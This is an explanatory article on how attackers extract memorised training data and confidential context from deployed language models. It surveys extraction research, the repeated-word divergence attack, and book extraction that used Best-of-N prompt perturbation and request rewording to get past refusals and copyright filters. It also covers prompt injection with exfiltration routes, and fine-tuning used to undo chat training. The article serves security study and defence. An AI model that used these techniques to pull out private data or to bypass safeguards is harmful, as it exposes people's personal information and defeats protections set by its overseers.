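# How attackers extract training data and confidential context from deployed AI models, and why repairs may not hold

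## Where a deployed model keeps sensitive information, and what counts as a vulnerability

Companies sell language models, which are programs that continue text, as assistants that answer questions, search files and handle email. These assistants can disclose information that its owner meant to keep private. Some of that information comes from the model's training text, and the rest from text the assistant receives while it works, such as hidden instructions, a user's messages and connected documents. Researchers have extracted both kinds from commercial products. Developers repair the flaws they hear about, but a repair that stops one attack may not stop another.

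Harrow Heating, a fictional company used here as an example, sells and services boilers. It rents a language model from a developer and trains it further on 40,000 old support tickets to teach it about the firm's products and tone. Customers talk to the model in a chat window on the company's website. Staff use a version of it that can also read their email, search the web and remember earlier chats. Both versions start from a page of instructions that users do not see.

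Harrow has sensitive information in each of these places. One ticket contains a customer's home address and the code to her key safe. The hidden instructions specify the largest discount the assistant may offer. An email in the finance manager's inbox discusses closing a depot. The memory feature has saved a note that a dispatcher is pregnant, because she once asked about leave.

The ticket left a trace in the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that make up the model. The discount, the email and the note enter the context, which is all the text the model works from when it answers. Every conversation also passes through the serving machinery: the servers, caches, logs and network connections that run the model for many users at once.

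| Place | What it holds at Harrow | Who can reach it | What a repair would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Traces of the tickets and of the developer's own training text | Anyone who can send the model a message, website visitors included | The numbers themselves, by retraining without the data or by altering them until the text is gone |
| Context | The discount limit, emails, search results, the note about the dispatcher | The user in the chat, and anyone whose text the assistant reads | What goes into the context, or what the assistant can do once it is there |
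| Serving machinery | Conversations in transit, in caches and in logs | Other users of the same service, someone watching the network, an intruder | The software around the model, which can itself stay as it is |

### The weights

A model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and only estimates which token should come next. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes how developers usually turn such a model into a product. They first train a base model solely to predict the next token in huge amounts of internet text. In alignment training, people then write sample answers and compare the model's attempts, and further rounds of training make the model more likely to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, here the 40,000 tickets. The production model is the version that users interact with, with filters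 and other safeguards around it.

Every stage of training adjusts the same numbers, called weights, which can encode a passage closely enough for the model to reproduce it word for word, even though they contain no document files. This is called memorisation, a term that also covers text an outsider can detect in the weights but not extract. Training data extraction means making the model output what it memorised. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) reports experiments in which birthdays, email addresses and home addresses were especially prone to leak from current models. Web text also contains material published by accident. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, cite a security firm that found about 12,000 working passwords and access keys in one archive of crawled web pages, part of a collection that several large developers use for training.

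By Mireshghallah and Li's reasoning, Harrow should worry more about the tickets than about the web text. Fine-tuning comes last and repeats a small set of examples more often, which favours memorisation. Mireshghallah and Li also call word-for-word leakage of the original training text overrated as a privacy threat. That is contestable, since Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) extracted such text from ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. Harrow doesn't need to settle the dispute, because its tickets were never public.

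Access to secrets in a model's weights can't be restricted by user. Harrow can set permissions on a folder of tickets, but a stranger in the website chat queries the same weights as the managing director. Alignment training offers less protection than it appears to. It makes the model less likely to output memorised text, but Nasr and colleagues concluded that it does not remove the memorisation.

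A real repair therefore has to change the model's weights. NIST describes two ways to do this after training. Retraining without the sensitive records is expensive but gives the stronger guarantee. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to cancel the records' influence. It costs less, but researchers have recovered supposedly unlearned data from models treated this way. Harrow would have done better to delete addresses and codes from the tickets before fine-tuning. It could also have trained with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one training record can change what the model is likely to output.

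### The context

Harrow's software rebuilds the context for each answer. It starts with the system prompt, the hidden page of instructions, then adds any saved memories, the conversation so far, and whatever emails, files or search results the assistant has fetched.

The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens. NIST traces many of the security problems of language-model applications to instructions and data arriving through the same channel, which means that text meant as data can act as an instruction. Prompt injection is text that exploits this to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker is the user, for example a website visitor who gets the assistant to set its hidden instructions aside and reveal the discount limit. It is indirect when the text arrives in content that the assistant reads on someone else's behalf. In *Prompt injection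 is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve it. At Harrow, an outsider would need only the finance manager's email address to send such text.

An outsider who plants instructions in an email cannot see the chat, so they need an outbound channel. This is any route, such as forwarding an email, that carries information from the context to the attacker. NIST also lists less obvious routes, such as a request to a web address the attacker controls, with the stolen text written into the address, or an image that the chat window loads from such an address.

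Mireshghallah and Li, borrowing from the programmer and writer Simon Willison, name three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. Harrow's website version has no access to the mailboxes. The staff version has all three capabilities because they make it useful. Researchers have been slow to study leaks through assistants that act on a user's behalf. Of the 1,322 AI privacy papers from 2016 to 2025 that Mireshghallah and Li counted, 2.0% dealt with such leaks, while 48.4% dealt with leakage of training data. Part of the gap exists because chatbots weren't connected to mailboxes for most of that period.

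Context can also leak without an attacker. *Position* mentions that an assistant in voice mode might speak private details aloud in public. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) studies a subtler leak. It places a random selection of a user's stored memories after a fixed system prompt, gives the model tasks, and tests whether the output reveals that a particular memory, such as a pregnancy, was in the context. The output can reveal this without mentioning the memory. Suppose the assistant has a stored memory that Harrow's dispatcher is pregnant, and it steers her away from the climbing wall when she asks for help planning a team outing. A colleague who reads the plan might infer that she is pregnant.

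How much a context leak matters depends heavily on what leaks. 0din's *Security Boundaries*, the severity guide of a programme that pays for reports of AI flaws, rates extraction of a system prompt as "Low" and notes that not everyone treats system prompts as confidential. That rating seems right for a system prompt that only gives advice on tone, but too low for one that contains a password. Harrow can remove the discount limit from the system prompt right away. It can't remove the email from the context, because reading email is the assistant's job, so the repair there has to limit what the assistant can do after it has read something hostile.

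Text can also move from the context into the weights. Mireshghallah and Li found in September 2025 that the consumer versions of the major assistants used conversations for training unless the user opted out. With some providers, clicking thumbs-up could submit the whole conversation for training even if the user had opted out. Business contracts usually exclude such training. But if Harrow fine-tunes its model again next year on this year's chats, the information about the dispatcher's pregnancy will move from a note that Harrow can delete into weights that it can't easily edit.

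### The serving machinery

A side channel is an unintended signal, such as timing or message size, that reveals information without the model stating it. A shared cache can create one. To save computation, a server may store its work on a piece of text and reuse it when the same text comes in again, so the second reply starts sooner. An attacker who sends guesses and times the replies can then learn what other people have been asking. Adversa AI, a security vendor, relays a November 2024 press report on one such attack, called InputSnatch. That is weak evidence for how well the attack works on any given product, but the mechanism is straightforward. Operators can fix the problem without changing the model's weights, either by no longer sharing the cache between customers or by hiding the difference in timing.

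The same machinery can also leak data through ordinary security failures. Mireshghallah and Li list several from 2025. The security firm Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek open to the public internet, with over a million lines of logs that included chat histories and secret keys. A flaw in Meta's chatbot let users see other people's private prompts. The model plays no part in such failures, and the same mistakes could expose records at a business that doesn't use AI.

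Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems has a category for attacks that infer training data, weights or users' inputs through the model itself, while misconfigured storage falls under the company's existing rules for information disclosure. This distinction is sensible, but some attacks don't fit it neatly. For example, someone who times a shared cache uses the model's normal interface, but the information leaks from the software around the model.

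### Vulnerability, exploit and repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that someone could attack, and an exploit is a particular attack that uses that flaw. The difference is easiest to see in databases, where programmers have dealt with it for nearly thirty years.

Suppose Harrow's website looks up customers by pasting whatever a visitor types into a database command. A visitor who types a fragment of the database's command language instead of a name can get the database to run it and delete the customer table. Harrow could add a filter that rejects any input containing the words of the delete command. This would stop that exploit, but not a visitor who phrases the command differently or copies the table instead of deleting it. Harrow could instead fix the underlying vulnerability with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's input separate from the command so that the database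 never treats the input as a command.

In a language model, the vulnerability is memorisation of training text, and an exploit is a prompt that makes the model recall it. One such prompt made ChatGPT repeat a word many times until it drifted into reciting training text. A filter can easily block that prompt, but the text stays in the weights, where a different prompt may reach it. Security researchers call an attack adaptive when its designer knows the defence and designs the attack to get around it, and a filter against one known exploit is among the easiest defences to get around.

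In prompt injection, the flaw is that instructions and data share a single channel. Databases can separate the two with parameterised queries, but David C argues that language models have no equivalent because they only ever predict the next token. Training a model to favour its instructions, or marking which passages are data, imposes a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. He warns in particular against blocking known phrases, since an attacker can reword them endlessly. He concludes that prompt injection may never go away as SQL injection did, and advises designers to limit the damage a successful injection can do. "Repair" can therefore mean blocking a prompt, cutting an outbound channel or changing the weights, and a developer's announcement that it has fixed a leak is hard to evaluate without knowing which it did.

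Deciding whether a leak counts as a vulnerability is harder for AI models than for ordinary software. One reason, according to *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), is that many attacks on AI exploit systems that behave probabilistically, which complicates classification, reporting and repair. A prompt might produce a real address once in fifty tries and made-up ones the rest of the time. Microsoft (2023) counts extraction of training data, a system prompt or another user's inputs as a vulnerability only if the attacker can be confident enough that the result is accurate, and then bases severity on how sensitive the data is. By that standard, leaking the key-safe code would be serious, unlike leaking the assistant's instructions on tone.

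Two related problems, theft of a model's weights and copying of its abilities, call for different defences. Stealing the weights means breaking into the developer's servers, and the defence is ordinary computer security, regardless of what the model would say in a chat. Copying a model's abilities means querying it to build an imitation, which doesn't require recovering anyone's records. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, class this as a model-to-model attack, separate from model-to-data attacks.

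An undiscovered vulnerability is one that the developer does not know about, though an attacker may know it well. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which concerns recovering part of the model itself rather than its training data, notes that a second group found the same flaw at about the same time, and that malicious actors were likely to find it whether or not anyone published. People can also notice a flaw without understanding what it reveals. Nasr and colleagues found the flaw in ChatGPT on July 11, 2023, and reported it to OpenAI on August 30. In early August, several other researchers independently came across the same odd behaviour, and at least one posted about it publicly, but none realised that the strange text was training data.

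## How models memorise training text and how leakage is measured

A developer trains a language model by running it over a passage, measuring the probability it assigned to each token that came next, and adjusting the weights to raise those probabilities. The loss for a passage is the sum of −log(probability) over its tokens. A token assigned a probability of 0.99 adds 0.01 to the loss, and one assigned a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.

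The model can lower its loss on most text by learning grammar, facts and style, which also help with other passages. But no regularity of English predicts the four random digits of the key-safe code in Harrow's ticket. Unless the model stores the code, it can do no better than one chance in 10,000, for a loss of 9.2. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) that the perfect solution to the training task would be to memorise what follows every sequence of text in the training set.

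A model can memorise some of its training text even if its average loss on that text is only slightly lower than on unseen text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had an average loss on its training text only about 10% below its average loss on unseen text, but a few thousand passages with a loss near zero would hardly change an average over 40 gigabytes of web pages. Many people nevertheless assumed from small gaps like this that large models memorised almost nothing, because they expected memorisation to lower the training loss much more.

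### The GPT-2 extraction

Carlini, Tramèr and their co-authors searched for memorised passages in the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters (weights). They generated 600,000 samples and then had to identify which ones were copied from the training data. High probability alone was a poor guide, because GPT-2 also gave high probability to junk such as one sentence repeated many times. Comparing GPT-2 with an ordinary file-compression program worked better. Text that GPT-2 predicted easily but the compressor could not shrink much was often memorised.

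Researchers picked 1,800 model outputs that might be memorised, searched the web for them and asked OpenAI to check them against the training set. Of these, 604 were copies of training text. Most were mundane text such as headlines, error logs and software licences. But 32 contained contact details, half of them belonging to private individuals, and one gave the usernames from a chat that appeared in a single training document.

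The experiment also gave some evidence that repetition and model size may affect memorisation. One page in the training set listed the same web links many times. Given the same prompt, the largest GPT-2 reproduced every link that appeared at least 33 times, while the smallest reproduced none.

### What raises the chance

Carlini, Lee and colleagues measured these causes in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022). They used GPT-Neo, four open models of 125 million to 6 billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI trained on The Pile, a public text collection. They gave the model a training passage without its last 50 tokens and had it continue with the most likely token at each step. They counted the passage as extractable only if all 50 generated tokens matched the original.

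Models reproduced more training text when they were larger, when the text had more copies in the training data, and when the prompt was longer. All three relations were log-linear, so multiplying any one of these factors by a fixed amount added a roughly fixed number of percentage points to the share of test passages reproduced. A model ten times larger reproduced 19 percentage points more of the passages. The 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of passages with a 50-token prompt and 65% with a 450-token prompt. Models rarely reproduced passages that had only a few copies, but they did reproduce some.

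Those percentages are high because the team chose a test set full of repeated text. In a random sample, the largest model completed 7% of passages and the smallest 4%, even with 950 tokens of prompt, and the team concluded that at least 1% of The Pile was extractable from the largest. To check that the models weren't just guessing well, the team also tested a GPT-2 of similar size trained on different data. It completed about 6% of the repeated-text passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, against 40% for the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo.

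The effect of size held up in the other model families that the team tried, but the rest of the picture got messier:

- T5, a family that learns by filling gaps in text, memorised far less. Among passages with 100 copies, a 3-billion-parameter T5 memorised 3.5%, against 53.6% for a GPT-Neo of about that size.
- Removing duplicates from the training data cut memorisation threefold for passages with fewer than 35 copies. It did not help with passages that had well over 100, probably because the cleaning had missed near-duplicates.
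- A 66-billion-parameter model from the OPT family memorised a smaller share of The Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo did. OPT's training data overlapped with The Pile without being identical, and its developers had removed duplicates. The team could not tell whether the cleaning or the difference in data explained the result.

Nasr and colleagues later offered another explanation for OPT's results, which was that it had relatively little training for its size, and models trained for longer leaked more. The 2022 relations are therefore a good guide to whether leakage rises or falls within a model family, but not to how much a different model will leak. Today's commercial models are far larger than 6 billion parameters, and their developers mostly keep the training text secret, so outsiders can't rerun the test on them and can only guess whether the 19-point slope still applies.

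### Testing with and without the training text

The 2022 test measures discoverable memorisation and requires access to the training text. The tester splits a training passage into a beginning *p* and a continuation *x*, then prompts the model with *p*. If the model outputs *x*, then *x* is discoverably memorised. Usually *p* and *x* are each 50 tokens long, and the output must match *x* exactly.

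Extractable memorisation is what someone without the training set can get out. A passage *x* is extractable in this sense if that person can construct any prompt at all that makes the model output it. (The 2022 paper used the word "extractable" for the true-beginning test as well, which makes the literature confusing to read.)

At Harrow, an engineer could run the true-beginning test on all 40,000 tickets, but a stranger using the website chat wouldn't have the tickets. A former employee who remembers the ticket template and a customer's address is somewhere in between, probably closer to the engineer.

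Nasr and colleagues compared the two measures on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. For the outsider's attack, they prompted the model with five-token snippets of Wikipedia and collected several hundred billion tokens of output. The attack recovered 1,799 of the 5,010 passages that the true-beginning test had found, a little over a third. It also recovered 618 passages that the test had missed. The true-beginning test is therefore a useful proxy for what an outsider could extract, but not an upper limit.

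### Repeated queries

Nasr and colleagues suspected that the test missed those passages because it checks only one answer, generated by taking the most likely token at each step. Many products instead choose each token partly at random, so an attacker can get many different answers by repeating the same prompt. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, developed a measure that accounts for these repeated attempts.

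Suppose one query yields the passage with probability *q*. It fails with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* independent queries all fail with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance of getting the passage at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If each query has a probability *q* = 0.001 of producing the passage, the chance that 3,000 queries all fail is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the attacker has about a 95% chance of getting it. For a chance of at least *P*, the attacker needs *n* queries, where *n* ≥ log(1 − *P*) / log(1 − *q*).

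| Queries | *q* = 16.2% | *q* = 0.1% | *q* = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 83% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 63% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | over 99.99% | 95% | 3.0% |

A tester who can see the model's probabilities can calculate *q* from a single run over the passage instead of sending thousands of queries. *q* is the product of the probabilities of the passage's successive tokens, so it shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. If every token has a 90% chance, a 50-token passage has a chance of only 0.5%. Even a *q* of 0.1% therefore requires the model to give nearly every token a high probability.

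The 16.2% column comes from an example in Hayes and colleagues' paper. In the single-answer test, Pythia 12B, another open model, got the first 36 tokens of a continuation right. The true 37th token ranked second, so the model produced the wrong token and the rest of its answer diverged from the original. When tokens were chosen with some randomness, the model produced the whole passage about once in six queries.

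On Pythia 2.8B, the single-answer test extracted 1.3% of 10,000 examples from the published emails of the energy company Enron. With enough queries, the share rose to 9.04%. For the 12-billion-parameter version, the shares were 3.07% and 16.07%. The test can also overstate what ordinary users would see. A user of Pythia 2.8B would need more than 17 queries per email to have a 50% chance of extracting each one, for as many emails as the single-answer test reported.

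To check whether a model would produce almost anything by luck given enough tries, Hayes and colleagues tested it with emails that were not in the training data. With 500,000 queries per email, 0.3% of these unseen emails had at least a 90% chance of being extracted, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. The unseen emails came from a spam collection, which is not an ideal match for office correspondence, but a difference in style seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than tenfold.

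Other researchers have adopted the measure. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a toolkit for privacy audits, includes it, and *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that do not generate text strictly from left to right. The measure is particularly well suited to secrets, because an attacker with a list of candidates can often test them outside the model, by calling a phone number or, in Harrow's case, trying a code on the key safe.

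### Checking that a match is real

A model can invent a convincing address, so a tester needs evidence that an output was copied from training data. The researchers in the GPT-2 experiment searched the web by hand. Nasr and colleagues automated the search by combining four public training collections into nine terabytes of text. They indexed it with a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted by the characters that follow it. Because the list is sorted, a program can find a phrase by halving the search range at each step instead of reading the whole text. The index took up 45 terabytes, and building it and running all the searches took three weeks on one large machine.

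The researchers counted only matches of at least 50 tokens. To choose that length, they measured the overlap between the collections and news articles published after the collections were compiled. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap exceeded 25 tokens, and they doubled that to be safe. Roughly, if each token had an even chance of coinciding, 50 in a row would coincide less than once in a quadrillion tries. Predictable text, such as lists of numbers, is more likely to match by chance, so they filtered it out.

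The search still misses copies because nobody outside the developer has the complete training set. A manual web search for 494 ChatGPT outputs found 150 of them, while the nine-terabyte index contained only 70.

Researchers can't check private text this way. Harrow's tickets are in no public collection, so a researcher who saw the key-safe code in an output would have nothing to compare it with. Only Harrow, or a developer that had kept the fine-tuning file, could confirm the leak. Almost all the extracted passages in published counts were therefore already public, and nobody knows how much private text the unmatched outputs contained.

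A confirmed match with training data may be weaker evidence of memorisation than it looks. In *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) prompted a model that generates DNA sequences and looked for outputs that agreed across repeated queries. Of 888 groups of similar outputs, 85 matched long stretches of training data. But related organisms share long sequences, so a match can fit several records. Only 22 recoveries matched a single record and passed the other filters. Excluding sequences with a close relative in the collection that supplied the prompts left 11 or 4, depending on how "close" was defined. Boilerplate causes a milder version of the same problem in English text.

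### Whole books

People can learn little about their own documents from an average leakage rate. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) instead measured leakage from specific works, testing 200 books on 14 models that anyone can download. They moved a 100-token window along each book in steps of ten characters and computed the probability that the model would continue the first 50 tokens with the next 50. They counted a probability of 0.1% or more as extraction, and 0.1% is also the value of *q* in the worked example above.

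Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost completely. Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, and with no randomness in the choice of tokens, it generated a near-perfect copy of the book. Commercial chat models can also reproduce books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered four near-complete books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

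Cooper and colleagues say that nobody fully understands why models memorise some texts and not others. Famous novels are probably memorised because so many copies and quotations appear online, and few private documents are repeated that widely. Still, the result shows that a model can memorise little of its training text on average and yet reproduce one document in full. If Harrow's engineer reported that 1% of tickets leaked, the customer with the key safe would still want to know whether hers was one of them.

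### Personal data

Nasr and colleagues examined 15,000 outputs from their attack on ChatGPT and found memorised personal details in 16.9% of them. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal details, 85.8% contained real ones. Ordinary conversations with ChatGPT would give much lower rates.

Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) tested whether a prompt in another language can recover personal details from a model's English training text, in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*. They collected 4,695 email addresses, 9,005 Twitter handles and 3,000 phone numbers from web pages in The Pile, along with the text before each one. They translated that text into Italian, Spanish, French and German and used 200 tokens of it as the prompt. Some models still produced the exact address or number, and models with stronger multilingual ability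 reproduced a larger share of the details they had leaked in English. The team searched online for a sample of the translations and found no sign that the models could have learned from them.

Leakage dropped sharply when Nazare and colleagues paraphrased the text, even when the paraphrase was in English. This suggests that the models were recalling memorised text rather than guessing, since a paraphrase would normally keep the name needed to guess an email address. It also limits the attack, because the attacker needs something close to the original wording. The models were small, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and some have not been confirmed to have trained on The Pile. Even so, a privacy test run only in English can miss leaks. The researchers also cite earlier work on unlearning in which a fact deleted in English usually survived in Spanish or Chinese.

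An attacker who lacks the training text has to tell real details from invented ones. One method is membership inference, which uses the model's probabilities to judge whether a given text was in its training data. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction from Large Language Models*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) tested how much this helps. They took 1,000 passages that occur exactly once in The Pile, gave the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo the first 50 tokens of each, generated 20 continuations per passage and ranked them. With the best way of generating candidates, picking the most likely continuation gave the true one for 50.7% of passages. Most of the more elaborate ranking methods did about as well, a few did slightly better and some did worse.

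Half is a high rate for text with only one copy in the training data. The random sample from 2022 gave 4% to 7%, even with much longer prompts, so the passages in this benchmark are probably unusually easy to extract. The experiment still shows that a passage can leak without having been repeated. However, an attacker who acted on the top-ranked answer without checking it would be wrong about half the time.

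### Why a test gives a minimum

All these tests count the text a model produces in response to particular prompts, and small changes to a prompt can greatly change the result. In the 2020 experiments, Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-2 the opening digits "3.14159" and it continued correctly for 25 digits. When they put "pi is" in front, it produced 799 correct digits, including hundreds that were stored in its weights but that the first prompt had not extracted.

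Generating more output also reveals more memorised text. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo produced about 590,000 different memorised 50-token sequences in its first billion tokens of output. The total was estimated at 3.6 million or more by applying a standard statistical method to those results, but Nasr and colleagues found over 30 million when they generated 500 times as much text.

Tests that count only exact matches miss some leakage. According to Cooper and colleagues, a passage with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being reproduced word for word can often be extracted almost word for word on the first try. Such near-exact copies can still do harm, since a leaked key-safe code works even if the model gets a comma wrong in the sentence around it.

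Hayes and colleagues' 9.04% is a maximum only for one set of emails, one beginning for each email and one way of choosing tokens. A different prompt could exceed it. If Harrow's engineer tested every ticket and recovered nothing, that would show only that those prompts had failed. An upper limit on leakage has to come from how the model was trained, for instance with differential privacy.

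## Getting chat models to output their training data

Most of the models in those tests continue whatever text they receive, so a tester can type the start of a passage and read what comes next. Chat models are harder to test this way. The product puts each message into a conversation format, and the model starts writing only after a marker that opens its own turn, so it tends to answer the message instead of continuing it. Alignment training also makes it refuse some requests. Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT the opening of a passage about the BBC and asked it to continue. ChatGPT replied that they hadn't supplied complete information, although they later showed that it had memorised the passage.

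They also tried their usual attack, prompting with short random snippets, on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the version of ChatGPT they were testing. Of 50 million tokens of output, only 0.02% belonged to a 50-token sequence that also appeared in their nine-terabyte collection of web text. For another OpenAI model, tuned to follow instructions but not to hold conversations, the figure was at least 0.85%. Either ChatGPT had memorised far less than the other model, or it had memorised a similar amount and its chat training stopped it from outputting the text. Three kinds of attack have since produced evidence for the second explanation.

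### Repeating a word

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. The model repeated it several hundred times, then began writing unrelated text, a change they call divergence. Most of this text was nonsense, but a small part was copied word for word from the training data. An attacker only has to send the request many times and search the text that follows the repetitions.

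About $200 of queries produced several megabytes of training data, including more than 10,000 different passages. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports 27,171 passages for the same money, though its introduction still gives the older figure of more than 10,000. The attack made ChatGPT emit training data about 150 times as often as the random snippets had. In the strongest configuration, more than 5% of the output was copied directly from training data.

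The longest passage, at over 4,000 characters, was a website's terms of service. Others included whole poems, paragraphs from novels, computer code, a bitcoin address and the contact details of dozens of people. Over 93% of the passages came up only once, which suggests that spending more would have produced more new ones. Nasr and colleagues guessed that the total extractable text might reach a gigabyte, but that estimate assumes ChatGPT's output would follow the same curve as the much smaller GPT-Neo's.

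Researchers only partly understand why repetition has this effect. The attack worked only with words that are a single token. On the sibling model, whose probabilities were public, unlike ChatGPT's, the chance that the model would repeat such a word again fell from 90% to below 0.1% after about 250 repetitions. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% after several thousand repetitions.

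One explanation is that repeating a token may make the model act as if a new document has begun. Developers join many training documents into one long sequence and put a special marker at each boundary, so the model learns to disregard whatever came before the marker. OpenAI doesn't let users insert that marker, but Nasr and colleagues suspected that a long run of one token has a similar effect inside the model. In LLaMA 7B, an open model, they found that the internal signals for a repeated token grew steadily more like those for the marker that opens a document.

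*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) traces how Llama 2 processes a repeated word. Models normally give the first token of a text unusually high weight, and they identify it partly by the size of its internal representation. As a word repeats, its representation grows until the model processes the repetitions as the start of a text. Several other open models show similar patterns.

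This explains why the model drops its task, but not why ChatGPT then recites so much training text. All 12 open models that Nasr and colleagues tested also diverged, but they rarely produced memorised text. LLaMA 65B did so in fewer than 0.14% of cases. The researchers speculate that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on the same text many times, which increases memorisation. OpenAI has not published the training details needed to check this.

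The attack's success also depended on the word and the model. The most effective word made ChatGPT emit training text 164 times as often as the least effective, and no word worked on GPT-4. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro stopped repeating the word in 44% of 3,750 attempts, but $113 of queries recovered text from only 23 training documents. The attacker can't choose which training text comes out. OpenAI has since blocked the original request, so the ChatGPT figures describe a 2023 model and don't show what a user could do now.

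A follow-up test is more informative about alignment training. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from ChatGPT, which they therefore knew it had memorised. They gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each and asked for the rest. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of the passages exactly, compared with 75% for the sibling model.

The standard test would have missed more than 90% of a set of passages that ChatGPT had demonstrably memorised. Both models had memorised the same passages despite their different later training, so the passages probably came from the earlier training they shared. The comparison is indirect because OpenAI never released the base model behind the two models.

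### Continuing a book

A newer attack consists mostly of asking the model for the text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed and colleagues used a two-phase procedure to try to extract 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025.

Phase 1 checks whether the model will recite any of the book. The tester takes the book's first sentence or two, gives the model all but the end of that passage, and asks it to continue the text exactly as published. The phase succeeds if one unbroken run of words in the reply matches at least 60% of the withheld text.

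Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 followed the instruction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the team used a bypass called Best-of-N. It randomly changes the instruction, for example by switching capitalization, shuffling words or substituting lookalike characters, and sends one variant after another until the model complies. As with repeated queries, each attempt has a small chance of success, so more attempts make success more likely. The team allowed up to 10,000 variants.

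In Phase 2, the tester repeatedly asks the model to continue without giving it any more of the book. The requests stop when the model refuses or indicates that the text has ended, or when the query budget runs out.

To score the result, a program lines up the output with the book and marks the runs of words that match in order. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and drops anything shorter than 20 words. It then joins what remains across gaps of up to ten words and drops anything shorter than 100. The score is

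near-verbatim recall = matching words in the remaining blocks / words in the book.

A model that knows only the plot scores zero. The score also excludes words in the gaps and text that comes out in the wrong order, so it can miss some real extraction.

These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Prompt variants needed | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block | Cost of Phase 2 |
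|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Each row of the table is a single run, with settings the team chose separately for each model to extract as much text as possible, so the table doesn't rank the models by how much they memorised. GPT-4.1 scored 4.0% because it refused to continue after the first chapter. When the team restarted from the opening of each later chapter and retried after refusals, they could extract other memorised text. GPT-4.1 was also inconsistent in its refusals, sometimes turning down a request and then granting the identical one after a delay.

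Filters outside the model also blocked extraction until the team worked around them. Gemini's service at first returned empty replies with a notice about reciting copyrighted material, but the team got past this filter by adjusting the settings and rewording the requests. Claude refused when asked for long stretches of text at a time, so the team asked for shorter ones, which worked.

*Harry Potter* was an exception. Most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, even though the team had mainly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised. Claude also produced nearly all of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Phase 1 failed on all four models for *The Duchess War*, a novel from 2012. It also failed for a novel published on July 31, 2025, after the models' training data ended, as one would expect if the other books came from memory. With *A Game of Thrones*,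 GPT-4.1 passed Phase 1 and then wrote its own version of the opening, with the right characters and events but no matching blocks.

### Fine-tuning

Several developers sell fine-tuning. A customer uploads sample messages with the answers they want, and the developer trains a private copy of the model on them. Nasr and colleagues used this service to undo the chat training. In each of their 1,000 samples, the message was the first four to six tokens of a document and the answer was the whole document, so the model learned to continue text again. They then prompted it with random snippets from Wikipedia and counted copied text, excluding any that appeared in the samples.

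They did this with two sets of samples. One came from The Pile, and the other consisted of passages that the repeated-word attack had already extracted from ChatGPT. The table gives the share of output tokens that belonged to a copied 50-token sequence. (The starting figure for GPT-3.5 differs from the 0.02% above because it comes from a separate, smaller test.)

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After samples from The Pile | After samples of extracted text |
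|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.8% | 11.35% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.0% | 0.12% | 1.44% |

Fine-tuning cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4, which the team could fine-tune only with special research access. The repeated-word attack had failed on GPT-4, but whatever protected the model from that attack did little against fine-tuning.

Meta published Llama 2 both before and after its chat training, and comparing the two versions gives an idea of how much this attack still misses. The version without chat training scored 4.11%, and fine-tuning the chat version recovered only about a third of that.

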